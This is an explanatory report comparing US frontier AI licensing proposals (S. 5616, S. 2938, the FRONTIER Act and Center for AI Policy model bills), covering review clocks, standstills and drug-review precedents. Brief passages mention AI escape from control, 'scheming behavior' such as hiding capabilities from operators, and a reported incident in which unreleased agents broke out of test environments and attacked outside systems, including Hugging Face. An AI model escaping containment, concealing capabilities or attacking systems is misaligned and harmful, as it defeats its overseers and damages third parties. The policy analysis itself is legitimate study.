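# Review timelines and approval procedures in proposed US frontier AI licensing bills

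## The US proposals for approving frontier AI models before release

Pre-deployment approval is regulation that requires a government decision or evaluation before a company releases a product. The United States requires it for new drugs and nuclear reactors, but no federal statute requires it for artificial intelligence. Since September 2023, senators, representatives and one advocacy group have published seven proposals for federal control over the release of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Some would create a license and others a permit or a review, while the most recent barely qualifies as an approval scheme. None was law as of December 2026.

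Several states have passed disclosure laws instead of approval laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined, but it doesn't need permission to release a model and can do so the same day it publishes the report. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with the California law as closely related statutes. Under an approval law, a developer can't release a finished model to outside users until an official approves it. Most of the debate over the approval bills is about how long the official may take and on what grounds they may refuse.

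### The basic vocabulary

A law for frontier models needs a test that companies can apply themselves, preferably before paying for training. Capability is hard to measure and harder to write into a statute, so drafters have instead used a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a bill applies. All three bills introduced in Congress set it at 10^26 operations. Training compute is easy to check, but it doesn't measure what a model can do.

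Deployment means giving anyone outside the developer access to a model, including by publishing its weights, the trained parameters, which anyone can then copy and run. Two Senate bills, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) and the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), define the word almost identically, as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access "outside the custody of the developer". The House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), excludes access that a developer gives mainly so that someone can help develop or evaluate the model. Handing an unreleased model to an outside testing firm is therefore not deployment under the House bill, though it arguably is under the wording of the Senate bills. Running a model only for the company's own staff is not deployment under any of the three.

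A review clock is the period within which the reviewer must finish, counted from an event named in the bill. In S. 5616, it is 90 days from the day the reviewing office accepts the developer's written notice (§5(d)(5)). A standstill is a rule that forbids deployment while the review is pending. If a bill has a 90-day clock but no standstill, a developer could release a model on the first day and be refused on the last, by which time copies of the weights might have spread widely. The default rule determines what happens if the clock runs out with no decision. The law may treat a missed deadline as approval or as refusal, or it may leave the outcome unspecified and open to dispute between the developer and the government.

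### Frameworks, model legislation and bills

The seven proposals include frameworks, model legislation and introduced bills, which differ in legislative status. A framework is a policy outline in ordinary prose that members of Congress circulate to gather support and comments, and it cannot be voted into law. Model legislation is statutory text that an outside group writes in the hope that a member will adopt it. Until one does, it has no bill number and no committee. An introduced bill has both, and Congress could in principle enact it as it stands.

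Introduced bills also expire if both chambers have not passed them by the end of the two-year Congress. The House that meets after an election is a new body and does not inherit its predecessor's unfinished bills. The Senate follows the same practice, although about two thirds of its members carry over. To revive an expired bill, a sponsor must introduce it again under a new number and start over in committee. S. 5616's sponsors introduced it on December 19, 2024, which left fifteen days to pass it before the 118th Congress ended.

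### From the 2023 framework to the FRONTIER Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, released the first of these proposals, a short bipartisan framework, in September 2023. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would have to register information about their models. Licensees would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting, and the body could audit license applicants. These conditions apply more to a company's general practices than to any particular model, and the framework does not specify what test result would keep a model off the market.

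In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a narrower framework covering extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have required developers to undergo an evaluation and obtain a license before releasing a model. The license tier would have determined how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The senators left open whether a new agency, an interagency body or an existing department should run the scheme. Neither their framework nor the Blumenthal–Hawley outline appears to specify a review period.

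The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, released a more detailed proposal the same month. Its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, covers permits, hardware monitoring, civil liability and emergency powers. According to the group's announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a new federal agency called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration would issue the permits.

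The four senators turned their framework into a bill at the end of the year, with Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. S. 5616 would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce under a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary (§4), who could prohibit the deployment of a model after review (§5(e)). The sponsors' announcement, published by Hassan's office as *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, compares the procedure to that of CFIUS, the federal interagency committee that examines foreign investments for security risks. The bill drops the framework's tiers, which included a middle option for models too risky for open release but safe enough for vetted customers. It gives the Under Secretary power to prohibit deployment but no express power to allow it in part. A developer must evaluate its model and notify the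 office, which may then choose to review it, but the developer does not need a license.

In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy published a second piece of model legislation, the *Responsible AI Act (RAIA)* (2025). It kept the permits and the dedicated government office but based the permits on independent private audits.

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (§5(a)). Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request, and no one could deploy a covered model without complying (§4). The bill does not include a license or an approval decision. Instead, it returns to the licensing idea from 2023 by requiring the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a report within 360 days that recommends "certification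 procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures" based on the test data (§5(c)). The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. S. 2938 is best read as a compulsory testing program that might lead to licensing later, though its ban on deployment already gives it some of the force of an approval law.

The newest of the seven is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, dates the bill to July 23, 2026, and lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill came out of a much larger discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte circulated in June. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft also included provisions from bipartisan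 bills on cybersecurity, the workforce and fraud. The FRONTIER Act does not require government approval of a model. Instead, the government licenses private assessors, called independent verification organizations, who examine the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill is included here because that emergency power covers deployment and because it was the bill Congress was still working on at the end of 2026.

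### The thresholds

The bills share a threshold of 10^26 but differ in which models they cover. S. 2938 covers any AI system above the threshold, whether general-purpose or specialized (§3(1)). S. 5616 also requires that the model be either broadly capable or designed for outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities, and that it be accessible to users in the United States (§3(3)). Read literally, the access condition fits badly with a review before release, when no user has access. It is presumably meant to cover models that a developer intends to offer to Americans, but the definition is not worded that way. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and it counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run (§2(12)). A developer could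 therefore cross the threshold by improving a model that started below it.

S. 5616 also sets a second threshold, for data centers. Owners must report a data center's location to the office if it has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and fast enough internal networking (§§3(2), 8(a)). Running constantly at that maximum, a data center would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

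Only the FRONTIER Act also classifies developers by revenue and spending. A "large" developer has, together with its affiliates, taken in more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending (§2(15), (22)). Only very large developers must hire a private assessor, which is the heaviest duty. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a laboratory that has spent $12 billion on AI development but earned $3 billion in revenue stays out of the top tier, and one with almost no sales stays out of both tiers, however powerful its model.

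Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. When the sponsors of S. 5616 announced it in December 2024, they said that it was limited to models "still yet to be developed". As hardware gets cheaper, a static threshold covers more developers every year, and as training methods improve, a model below it can match what once took more computing. The bills differ in how they allow for updates. Under S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce can only recommend changes to Congress, at least every two years. S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition by rule, but it takes effect only once Congress has enacted a joint resolution approving it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds without going back to Congress, but not lower them (§3(f)). The Under Secretary could use this power to exclude harmless models that cross the thresholds, but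 not to cover dangerous models below them.

### Status in December 2026

Congress has enacted very little AI legislation of any kind. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm last updated in June, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers nonconsensual sexual images. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in mid-October that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law and would be out of session until after the midterm elections.

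S. 5616 is no longer pending, and Romney has left the Senate. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, and LegiScan's page on *US HB9925* (2026) shows it pending in Energy and Commerce. OpenAI endorsed the act's independent audits in September, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Both pending bills expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

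The FRONTIER Act seems likely to return in a different form. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone of New Jersey to take over the committee that holds the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes would require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

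Other proposals have appeared since July, most of them well short of a bill:

- Representative Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- A bipartisan group of senators was close to introducing a safety bill in September, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. The senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds a power to block models. In October The News International, in *What Anthropic's draft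 AI bill would let Washington block?*, named John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz as the drafters of a Senate bill on catastrophic risks.
- Senator Maria Cantwell published six principles on October 7, among them mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, as Stiffler (2026) reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.
- The AI developer Anthropic has circulated a draft under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to CNA.

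A power to block or shut down a model does not by itself require developers to seek approval before release. In this respect, the proposals of late 2026 are further from licensing than the two frameworks the senators started with.

| Proposal | Date | Threshold | Responsible body | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | No compute figure | New independent oversight body | Outline only; its authors introduced S. 2938 in 2025 |
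| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework | April 2024 | 10^26 operations | Left open | Outline only; basis of S. 5616 |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (Center for AI Policy) | April 2024 | Risk levels; no compute figure in the announcement | New Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration | Model legislation |
| S. 5616 | December 2024 | 10^26 operations, plus breadth or a listed dangerous field | New review office in the Department of Commerce | Lapsed in January 2025 |
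| Responsible AI Act (Center for AI Policy) | April 2025 | No compute figure in the announcement | Dedicated government office, relying on private audits | Model legislation |
| S. 2938 | September 2025 | 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee; not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | 10^26 operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Department of Commerce, with licensed private assessors | In House committees; Trahan reportedly rewriting it |

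## When a model must wait, and how long review may take

Three of the proposals are detailed enough to show whether a slow review would disadvantage the government or the developer. Under S. 5616, it would mostly disadvantage the government, because nothing in the bill expressly stops a developer from releasing its model during the review. Under S. 2938 and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, it would disadvantage the developer, who can't go ahead until officials have what they asked for. This difference depends on a few words in each text, and it probably matters more than the number of days.

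### S. 5616: a 90-day clock and no express standstill

A developer that followed S. 5616 to the letter would go through these steps:

1. The developer runs an evaluation that the Under Secretary has designed, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks (§§5(c), 8(d)(1)).
2. It sends the Under Secretary a written notice along with its findings (§8(d)(2)).
3. The Under Secretary accepts the notice, which starts the 90-day clock (§5(d)(5)(A)).
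4. The Under Secretary "may initiate a review" (§5(d)(1)(A)). Because the word is "may", the office can also let the model through without looking at it.
5. If there is a review, the office assesses the developer's results, asks for any further materials it needs, and finishes before the 90 days end (§5(d)(2)–(5)).
6. The office tells the developer the result within five more days (§5(d)(6)).

On paper, the process takes at most 95 days from acceptance, but the bill doesn't define acceptance or set a deadline for it. The office could delay the start of the 95 days by declining to accept a notice it found incomplete. For re-review, which a developer can request after a refusal, the 90 days run from receipt of the request (§5(d)(5)(B)). Courts usually assume that such differences in wording are deliberate. This one is probably meant to let the office send back inadequate submissions, which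 is reasonable, but a developer can't count on an answer within 95 days of mailing its notice.

A developer might also not know whether its model is under review. The office has to report results only if it opens a review, and it doesn't have to announce that it has opened one or decided against it. A developer that has heard nothing by day 95 can't tell whether the office chose not to review its model or is late with the results. The office also has no deadline for opening a review, but the 90-day period runs regardless, so an office that starts on day 80 has ten days left. The period keeps running while the office waits for materials, so a developer that answers slowly leaves less time for the review. The office's main protection against this is that it can refuse a model whose risks it considers insufficiently mitigated.

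These gaps matter more because the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to wait for an answer after giving notice. Its only ban on deployment, §9(a), applies to a model "that has been prohibited from deployment by the Under Secretary". A developer that tests its model, sends notice on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday has met §8(d)'s requirement to evaluate and notify, and has not deployed a prohibited model. The developer must still test the model before release, and skipping the test could lead to a fine.

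The bill arguably implies a standstill. The heading of §5(d) is "Pre-Deployment Review", the duties fall on a person "seeking to deploy" a model, and a power to prohibit deployment makes little sense after deployment. This is a fair reading of what the sponsors wanted, but a weak basis for punishing anyone, because the bill's prison terms apply only to violations of §9(a) and courts read criminal statutes narrowly. An implied standstill also fits badly with optional review, since a developer would have to wait 95 days for a review that the office may never have started.

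If a developer released a model early and the office then prohibited it, the effect would depend on how the model was released. Deploying includes providing access, so a company that runs the model on its own servers would arguably be deploying it again every time it served a customer, and would have to shut the service off. A developer that released an open-weight model would have finished deploying it once it published the weights. The bill doesn't require the developer to recall them, and a recall wouldn't work.

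The bill has no default rule either. The office "shall" complete its review in 90 days, but the bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline. In Brock v. Pierce County (1986), the Labor Department had missed a 120-day deadline in a similar provision, and the Supreme Court held that the department could still act because Congress had not taken that power away. On this reasoning, the Under Secretary could still prohibit a model on day 150.

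The five-day limit is stricter. Notifying the developer within five days of finishing the review is one of the two conditions for prohibiting a model (§5(e)(1)(B)), so an office that waited a week after its decision to notify the developer might lose the power to enforce it. But the five days start when the review ends, not on day 90, so the condition gives the office no reason to finish its review sooner.

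In practice, the missing standstill largely substitutes for a default rule. When the review period ends, the developer may deploy the model, as it could from the first day, and the office may still prohibit it. This would give a cautious company little comfort, because it could launch on day 96 and receive a valid prohibition a month later, when customers already rely on the product.

#### Whether regulations could fill the gaps

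Two clauses let the Commerce Department fix some of this without going back to Congress. Under §8(e), the Secretary of Commerce may set timelines for the requirements in §8, including the duty to give notice. The Secretary could therefore require developers to give notice at least 95 days before deployment, which would in effect create a standstill. A developer that gave notice and launched the next day would be violating a regulation and could be fined up to $1 million a day (§9(d)), but would not face prison. This looks like the safest legal route, because a minimum notice period is plainly a timeline. However, §8(e) is optional, so a Secretary could decline to use it or repeal a predecessor's rule.

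The other clause, §5(f), requires the Under Secretary to issue regulations implementing §5 within a year of enactment. A rule under this clause that flatly banned deployment during review would be easier to challenge, because §5 lets the office prohibit a model only after reviewing it and finding insufficiently mitigated risks. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), courts decide what a clause like this permits without deferring to the agency's reading.

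Regulations could more easily treat silence as clearance than as refusal. The Under Secretary could announce that a developer may consider a model cleared after 95 days without a response. Treating silence as refusal would conflict with the bill, because any prohibition requires the Under Secretary to make a determination about the model's risks and give the developer an explanation (§5(e)(1)–(2)).

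The scheme would also start slowly. The department would have 180 days to set up the office, and the Under Secretary would have a year from enactment to design the evaluation and write the regulations. Developers can't run the evaluation until it exists, so models released in the first year would probably go unreviewed.

### S. 2938: a ban on deployment and no decision

Unlike the earlier bill, S. 2938 prohibits anyone from deploying a covered system in interstate or foreign commerce "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)" (§4(b)). Subsection (a) requires taking part in the Department of Energy's testing program and supplying materials on request. These may include code, training data, weights, the software through which the model runs, and details of its training and architecture.

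This bill sets no time limit on the wait. The program must offer testing and give participants a formal report on the risks it identifies (§5(b)), but there is no deadline for the report, and a developer's right to deploy doesn't depend on its findings. A developer that participated and handed over everything the Secretary asked for could release a model that did terribly in the tests, while one that refused to share its training data could not release even a harmless model. The ban is meant to make companies cooperate with the tests, and Congress would decide later what to do about the results.

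The bill allows 90 days to establish the program and 360 days to send Congress a plan. Both periods run from enactment, not from when a developer finishes a model or submits it for testing, so neither is a review period.

How long a developer waits therefore depends on what the Secretary asks for. A developer might enroll, receive no request and deploy the same day, before the department had tested anything. It might also receive repeated requests, since the bill doesn't limit their number. Nor does the bill set a deadline for the department to examine the answers or provide for a certificate of compliance. The department could delay a model by asking for more information, whether deliberately or through disorganization. Fines start at $1 million a day and have no upper limit (§4(c)), so few companies would launch with a request outstanding.

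The bill's only stated limit on requests is that the materials must be "necessary to carry out the program". A developer could challenge a request in court on that ground, but the program's tasks include assessing whether AI systems might escape human control (§5(b)(7)), which arguably requires a great deal of information. Challenging the delay itself would be harder, because courts can order an agency to take a step that a statute requires, but S. 2938 never requires the department to clear anyone.

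An indefinite hold might also raise a constitutional problem. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the litigation risks facing AI laws, concludes that approval rules may implicate procedural due process, the guarantee of notice and a fair hearing before the government takes away liberty or property. A developer kept waiting by repeated information requests, rather than refused with reasons, has no decision to contest at a hearing.

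#### Before the program exists, and after it ends

The ban in §4(b) has no start date, so it would normally take effect on the day of enactment, but the program might not exist for another 90 days. Read literally, nobody could lawfully deploy a model above 10^26 operations during that gap, because nobody could participate in a program that hadn't started. A court would probably avoid this result by holding that a developer can't breach a duty that is impossible to perform. Still, a company that launched such a model the week after enactment would risk penalties of at least $1 million a day if a court read the ban literally.

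A related problem is that no clause exempts models already on the market. Deployment includes providing access here too, so a company that kept serving an existing model would arguably have to comply. For most companies, this might mean only enrolling. But if the Secretary then asked for the training data of a model with millions of users, the company would have to hand it over or consider turning the model off. A grandfather clause would settle the question by exempting existing models or giving their developers a fixed period to comply.

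A similar flaw appears when the program ends. The bill's seven-year sunset applies only to the program, so the duty to participate and the ban that depends on it would remain in force. This is almost certainly an oversight, and one more sentence in the bill would fix it.

#### Handing over weights and code

The objection to surrendering weights is partly about security. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying for its training, and every additional copy makes theft more likely. A government store containing the weights of every leading American model would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. S. 2938 provides for classified testing but has no rules for storing, returning or deleting what developers hand over. S. 5616 has more safeguards. It would require procedures for protecting proprietary information (§5(a)(6)) and cybersecurity standards for how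 developers protect their weights (§7), and it would have developers run the main evaluation in-house.

Companies would also have to disclose commercial secrets. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, which partly addresses this concern, but it doesn't help a developer whose training data includes private user conversations or material licensed on the condition that it not be shared. Because supplying the materials is a condition of deployment, a developer that considered a request excessive could not withhold the data and launch its model while disputing the request.

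The sponsors argue in the bill's statement of purposes (§2(b)) that Congress should regulate on the basis of empirical testing and needs the government to collect the data. The program must use attacks at least as strong as those expected in the real world (§5(b)(2)) and look for "scheming behavior", which the bill defines to include a system hiding its true capabilities from the people who operate it (§3(14)). Both are hard to do properly with only an ordinary customer's access. With the weights, testers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as a thief could, and examine its internal workings as well as its answers.

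This is a good argument for giving government testers access to weights, but a weaker one for requiring developers to hand them over. Testers could run most of the same experiments on the developer's own machines, without creating another copy. The bill allows this, because a request "may include" weights but does not have to. But the Secretary alone makes that choice, so a developer could offer inspection on its premises but would have no right to insist on it.

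### The 2024 model bill: four permits at 60 days each

The Center for AI Policy published the text of its model bill in March 2024, on a page titled *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), and invited congressional offices to use part or all of it. In its April announcement, the Center argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risks themselves. The bill addresses this with a permit system, under which a developer can't lawfully go ahead until it has a permit.

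According to *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading of the bill, AI systems trained with less than 10^24 operations would initially count as "low-concern" and face no restrictions. Developers of "medium-concern" systems would register their training plans and test their models every month (§7). "High-concern" systems would need four separate permits, for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment (§8(a)). A hardware permit would cover one collection of machines, and a deployment permit would cover the final version of one model for a specified set of users. A developer that substantially changed either the model or its user base would have to apply again (§8(b)).

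Panels of three officials, chosen at random and assisted by private technical evaluators, would review each application within 60 days (§10(c)). The bill acknowledges that the agency may lack the capacity to do this, and Mowshowitz thought the drafters should have been less "blasé" about it. He mentions no rule that would approve an overdue application automatically. Without one, a developer would still have no permit after 60 days, and using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanor (§15(c)). The developer would therefore have to keep waiting, whereas under the wording of S. 5616 a missed deadline leaves a developer free to launch.

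The total wait depends on when the developer files the four applications. If the agency met its deadlines, a developer that filed all four on the same day would wait 60 days, while one that filed each only after receiving the previous permit would wait 240 days, or about eight months. Neither extreme is very realistic. The agency would judge a deployment application partly on evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended, and a developer can't show this for a model it hasn't trained yet.

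A sensible developer would probably apply for hardware and training together, train the model, and then apply for weights and deployment together. The reviews would take 120 days in total, but the first 60 would pass while the company was still preparing its data and machines. The finished model would wait 60 days, compared with 90 under S. 5616. This assumes the panels approve everything the first time. They can also impose conditions or ask for revisions, and a revised application could extend the wait well past 60 days.

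A worse delay could come in the middle of training. A developer of a medium-concern system would have to stop if the system scored 80 percent on any listed benchmark in a monthly test, because it would then count as high-concern and require permits. The model would be left half-trained and a very expensive cluster of chips would sit idle until the panel decided. Developers could avoid this by applying for a permit in advance whenever they thought a model might reach that score, but this would add to the agency's workload.

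Some developers would avoid most of this procedure. The bill has a grandfather clause for existing systems (§8(c)(1)) and a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialized tools such as fraud detection and weather forecasting (§8(d)(1)). The effect of these provisions was one point in dispute when Neil Chilson attacked the bill's proposed agency in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. The Center's executive director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts benign systems like weather models. Mowshowitz describes a slightly different procedure, in which developers of such systems would still have to fill in a form. The form is short, but they may also have to wait for someone to read it.

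Section 6(g) states that Congress intends to delegate broad authority to the agency, in anticipation of lawsuits over its power to fill gaps by regulation. The statement is aimed at the major questions doctrine, under which courts reject agency powers of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly granted them. S. 5616 has no equivalent, which is another reason to doubt that its Under Secretary could create a standstill under the general rulemaking clause.

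### The objection that review takes too much time

Frontier developers now release models so often that rivals' newer models could make a model out of date before its 90-day review ended. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between frontier releases at a leading lab was 49 days in 2026, whereas labs used to release about twice a year.

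That comparison is a bit unfair, because it assumes that one company waits while its rivals carry on. If every developer had to wait equally long, all launches would move back by three months and their order would stay the same. Under S. 5616, however, they wouldn't wait equally long. The office could review one company's model but not its competitor's, and a company that held back out of caution would fall behind one that launched the day after giving notice. On this point, developers might be better off with an express standstill for everyone than with the sponsors' vaguer text.

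A long wait also need not reduce the number of releases if the office can review several of a developer's models at once. A developer that finishes a model every 49 days and waits 95 days for each decision would have about two models under review at any time. It would still release one every 49 days, though its customers would always be using a model about two versions behind the latest. If the office could review only one model per developer at a time, releases would fall from about seven a year to fewer than four.

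The office's capacity may therefore matter more than the time it is allowed for each review. Five developers releasing at that pace would send it about 37 notices a year, and if it reviewed them all and took the full time, it would have nine or ten reviews open at once. S. 5616 authorizes $50 million for the office (§10), without specifying whether that amount is annual, and lets it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules (§4(d)(3)). The office might cope by reviewing only the models that looked most dangerous, which is a point in favor of the word "may". The bill also has no rule on when an updated model counts as a new one. If every minor update required a new notice, the office would receive many more.

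The office has at most 90 days and could finish sooner, but experience with drug reviews suggests that many decisions come just before a deadline. A refusal would add time, because re-review and appeal have their own 90-day deadlines.

Some harms of licensing would not show up as delays to any particular model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the view, held by people who would regulate the uses of AI rather than the models, that developers need to be free to experiment without burdensome licensing regimes. A company might drop an unusual design if it expected a longer review, and nobody could count the models it never built. The paper itself proposes regulating large developers as companies, which could make it unnecessary to review each model before release.

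#### Competition with China

The competition argument has already helped to defeat one proposed 90-day review period. An early draft of President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity reportedly asked developers to share covered models with the government for up to 90 days before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled that draft on May 21 after the president reportedly raised concerns that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. The order he signed on June 2 set up a voluntary review (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026), with access for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, 2026). The administration would presumably resist a 90-day period in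 a statute too, since it found that too long even for a voluntary scheme.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models. A Chinese developer that doesn't offer its model to Americans falls outside S. 5616. A developer that publishes its weights on a foreign website may fall within the bill's wording, but the Commerce Department would have little power over the developer. A review could then slow American companies while American customers downloaded the newest Chinese model for free.

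However, the waiting rules restrict only deployment. During a review, a developer could keep using its model internally, including for research and for building the next one. It would lose three months of sales, which pay for research, but that is a much smaller setback than stopping work. The sponsors of S. 5616 also considered competition with foreign rivals. The bill's opening section calls for the domestic industry to "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries" (§2(b)), and the bill limits the evaluation to five categories of risk (§5(c)(1)(D)).

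LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace of frontier development within a few days of each other in September 2026. Those calls make it harder to argue that American companies can't accept any delay, but they are not endorsements of a statutory wait. Unlike a slowdown agreed with China, an American review law would not hold back the Chinese competitors that worry opponents of these bills.

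#### Reviewing while the developer tests

The most practical reply to the objection that review would delay launches is that much of the review need not add time. Large developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and they need time for safety training and product work. If the government reviewed the model during those weeks, it would delay the launch only by the extra time its review took after that work was done.

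S. 2938 leaves the most room for review to overlap with development. Its definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" (§3(7)), so the Department of Energy could request materials and begin testing months before the planned release. The model bill would have the agency review hardware and training plans before there was any model to sell. The overlap is smaller under S. 5616 because the 90-day review begins only after the developer has run the government's evaluation and submitted its findings. Product work could continue during the review, but trials with outside customers arguably could not begin under a standstill, since giving anyone outside the company access counts as deployment.

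A developer in a hurry might submit an early version of its model and keep improving it during the review. The office would then be clearing a different model from the one the public eventually received. The bill has no rule on how much a model may change after notice, and it would need one for early submission to work. The rule would have to let developers make late safety fixes without restarting the review period, but stop them from adding dangerous capabilities after the review.

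Longer waits also carry a safety risk that defenders of review tend to overlook. The incidents that led up to the September calls for a slowdown involved unreleased models. According to LawAI, some had broken out of test environments inside AI companies and attempted cyberattacks, and in one case about 700 OpenAI agents hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A standstill would keep a finished model inside the company for up to three months longer. S. 5616 would apply cybersecurity standards there, but their stated purpose is to safeguard weights and other sensitive information (§7), not to stop a model from attacking outside systems.

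## What deadlines have done in drug, reactor and foreign-investment review

Federal agencies already review drugs, nuclear reactors and foreign acquisitions against fixed deadlines. Their experience helps test three worries about a 60- or 90-day AI review: that officials would bunch decisions just before the deadline and make them carelessly, that developers would restart the review period by withdrawing and refiling, and that a short-staffed office would miss its deadlines. All three happen in these existing reviews, though the evidence that bunching causes harm is disputed.

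### Drug review and the user-fee bargain

The history of drug review suggests that a deadline has little effect by itself. Since 1962 the drug statute has required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act on an application within 180 days of filing. In the 1980s its reviews often took more than two years, and the agency faced no penalty for being late.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to review goals. The FDA and the industry renegotiate the terms every five years, when Congress has to renew the law. The FDA currently aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of the filing date, which falls 60 days after submission. For priority drugs, the goal is six months. Counted from submission, the goals are 12 and eight months, according to Citeline's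 *User Fee Goal Dates*, and the FDA can add three months if the company submits a major amendment. The FDA can act on an application by turning it down, and a drug isn't approved automatically if the FDA misses its goal.

If the FDA missed the goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for personnel, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). The drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, although some of that growth came before the fees. Any measured effect of the 1992 law therefore combines the effects of deadlines and extra staff. S. 5616 would set a deadline without charging fees, which is closer to the 1962 arrangement.

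### Do reviewers rush at the deadline?

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine suggesting that the deadlines had made drug approvals less safe. They compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. About 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

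The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that agency official Douglas Throckmorton also said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, the group of drugs approved at other times should have been small.

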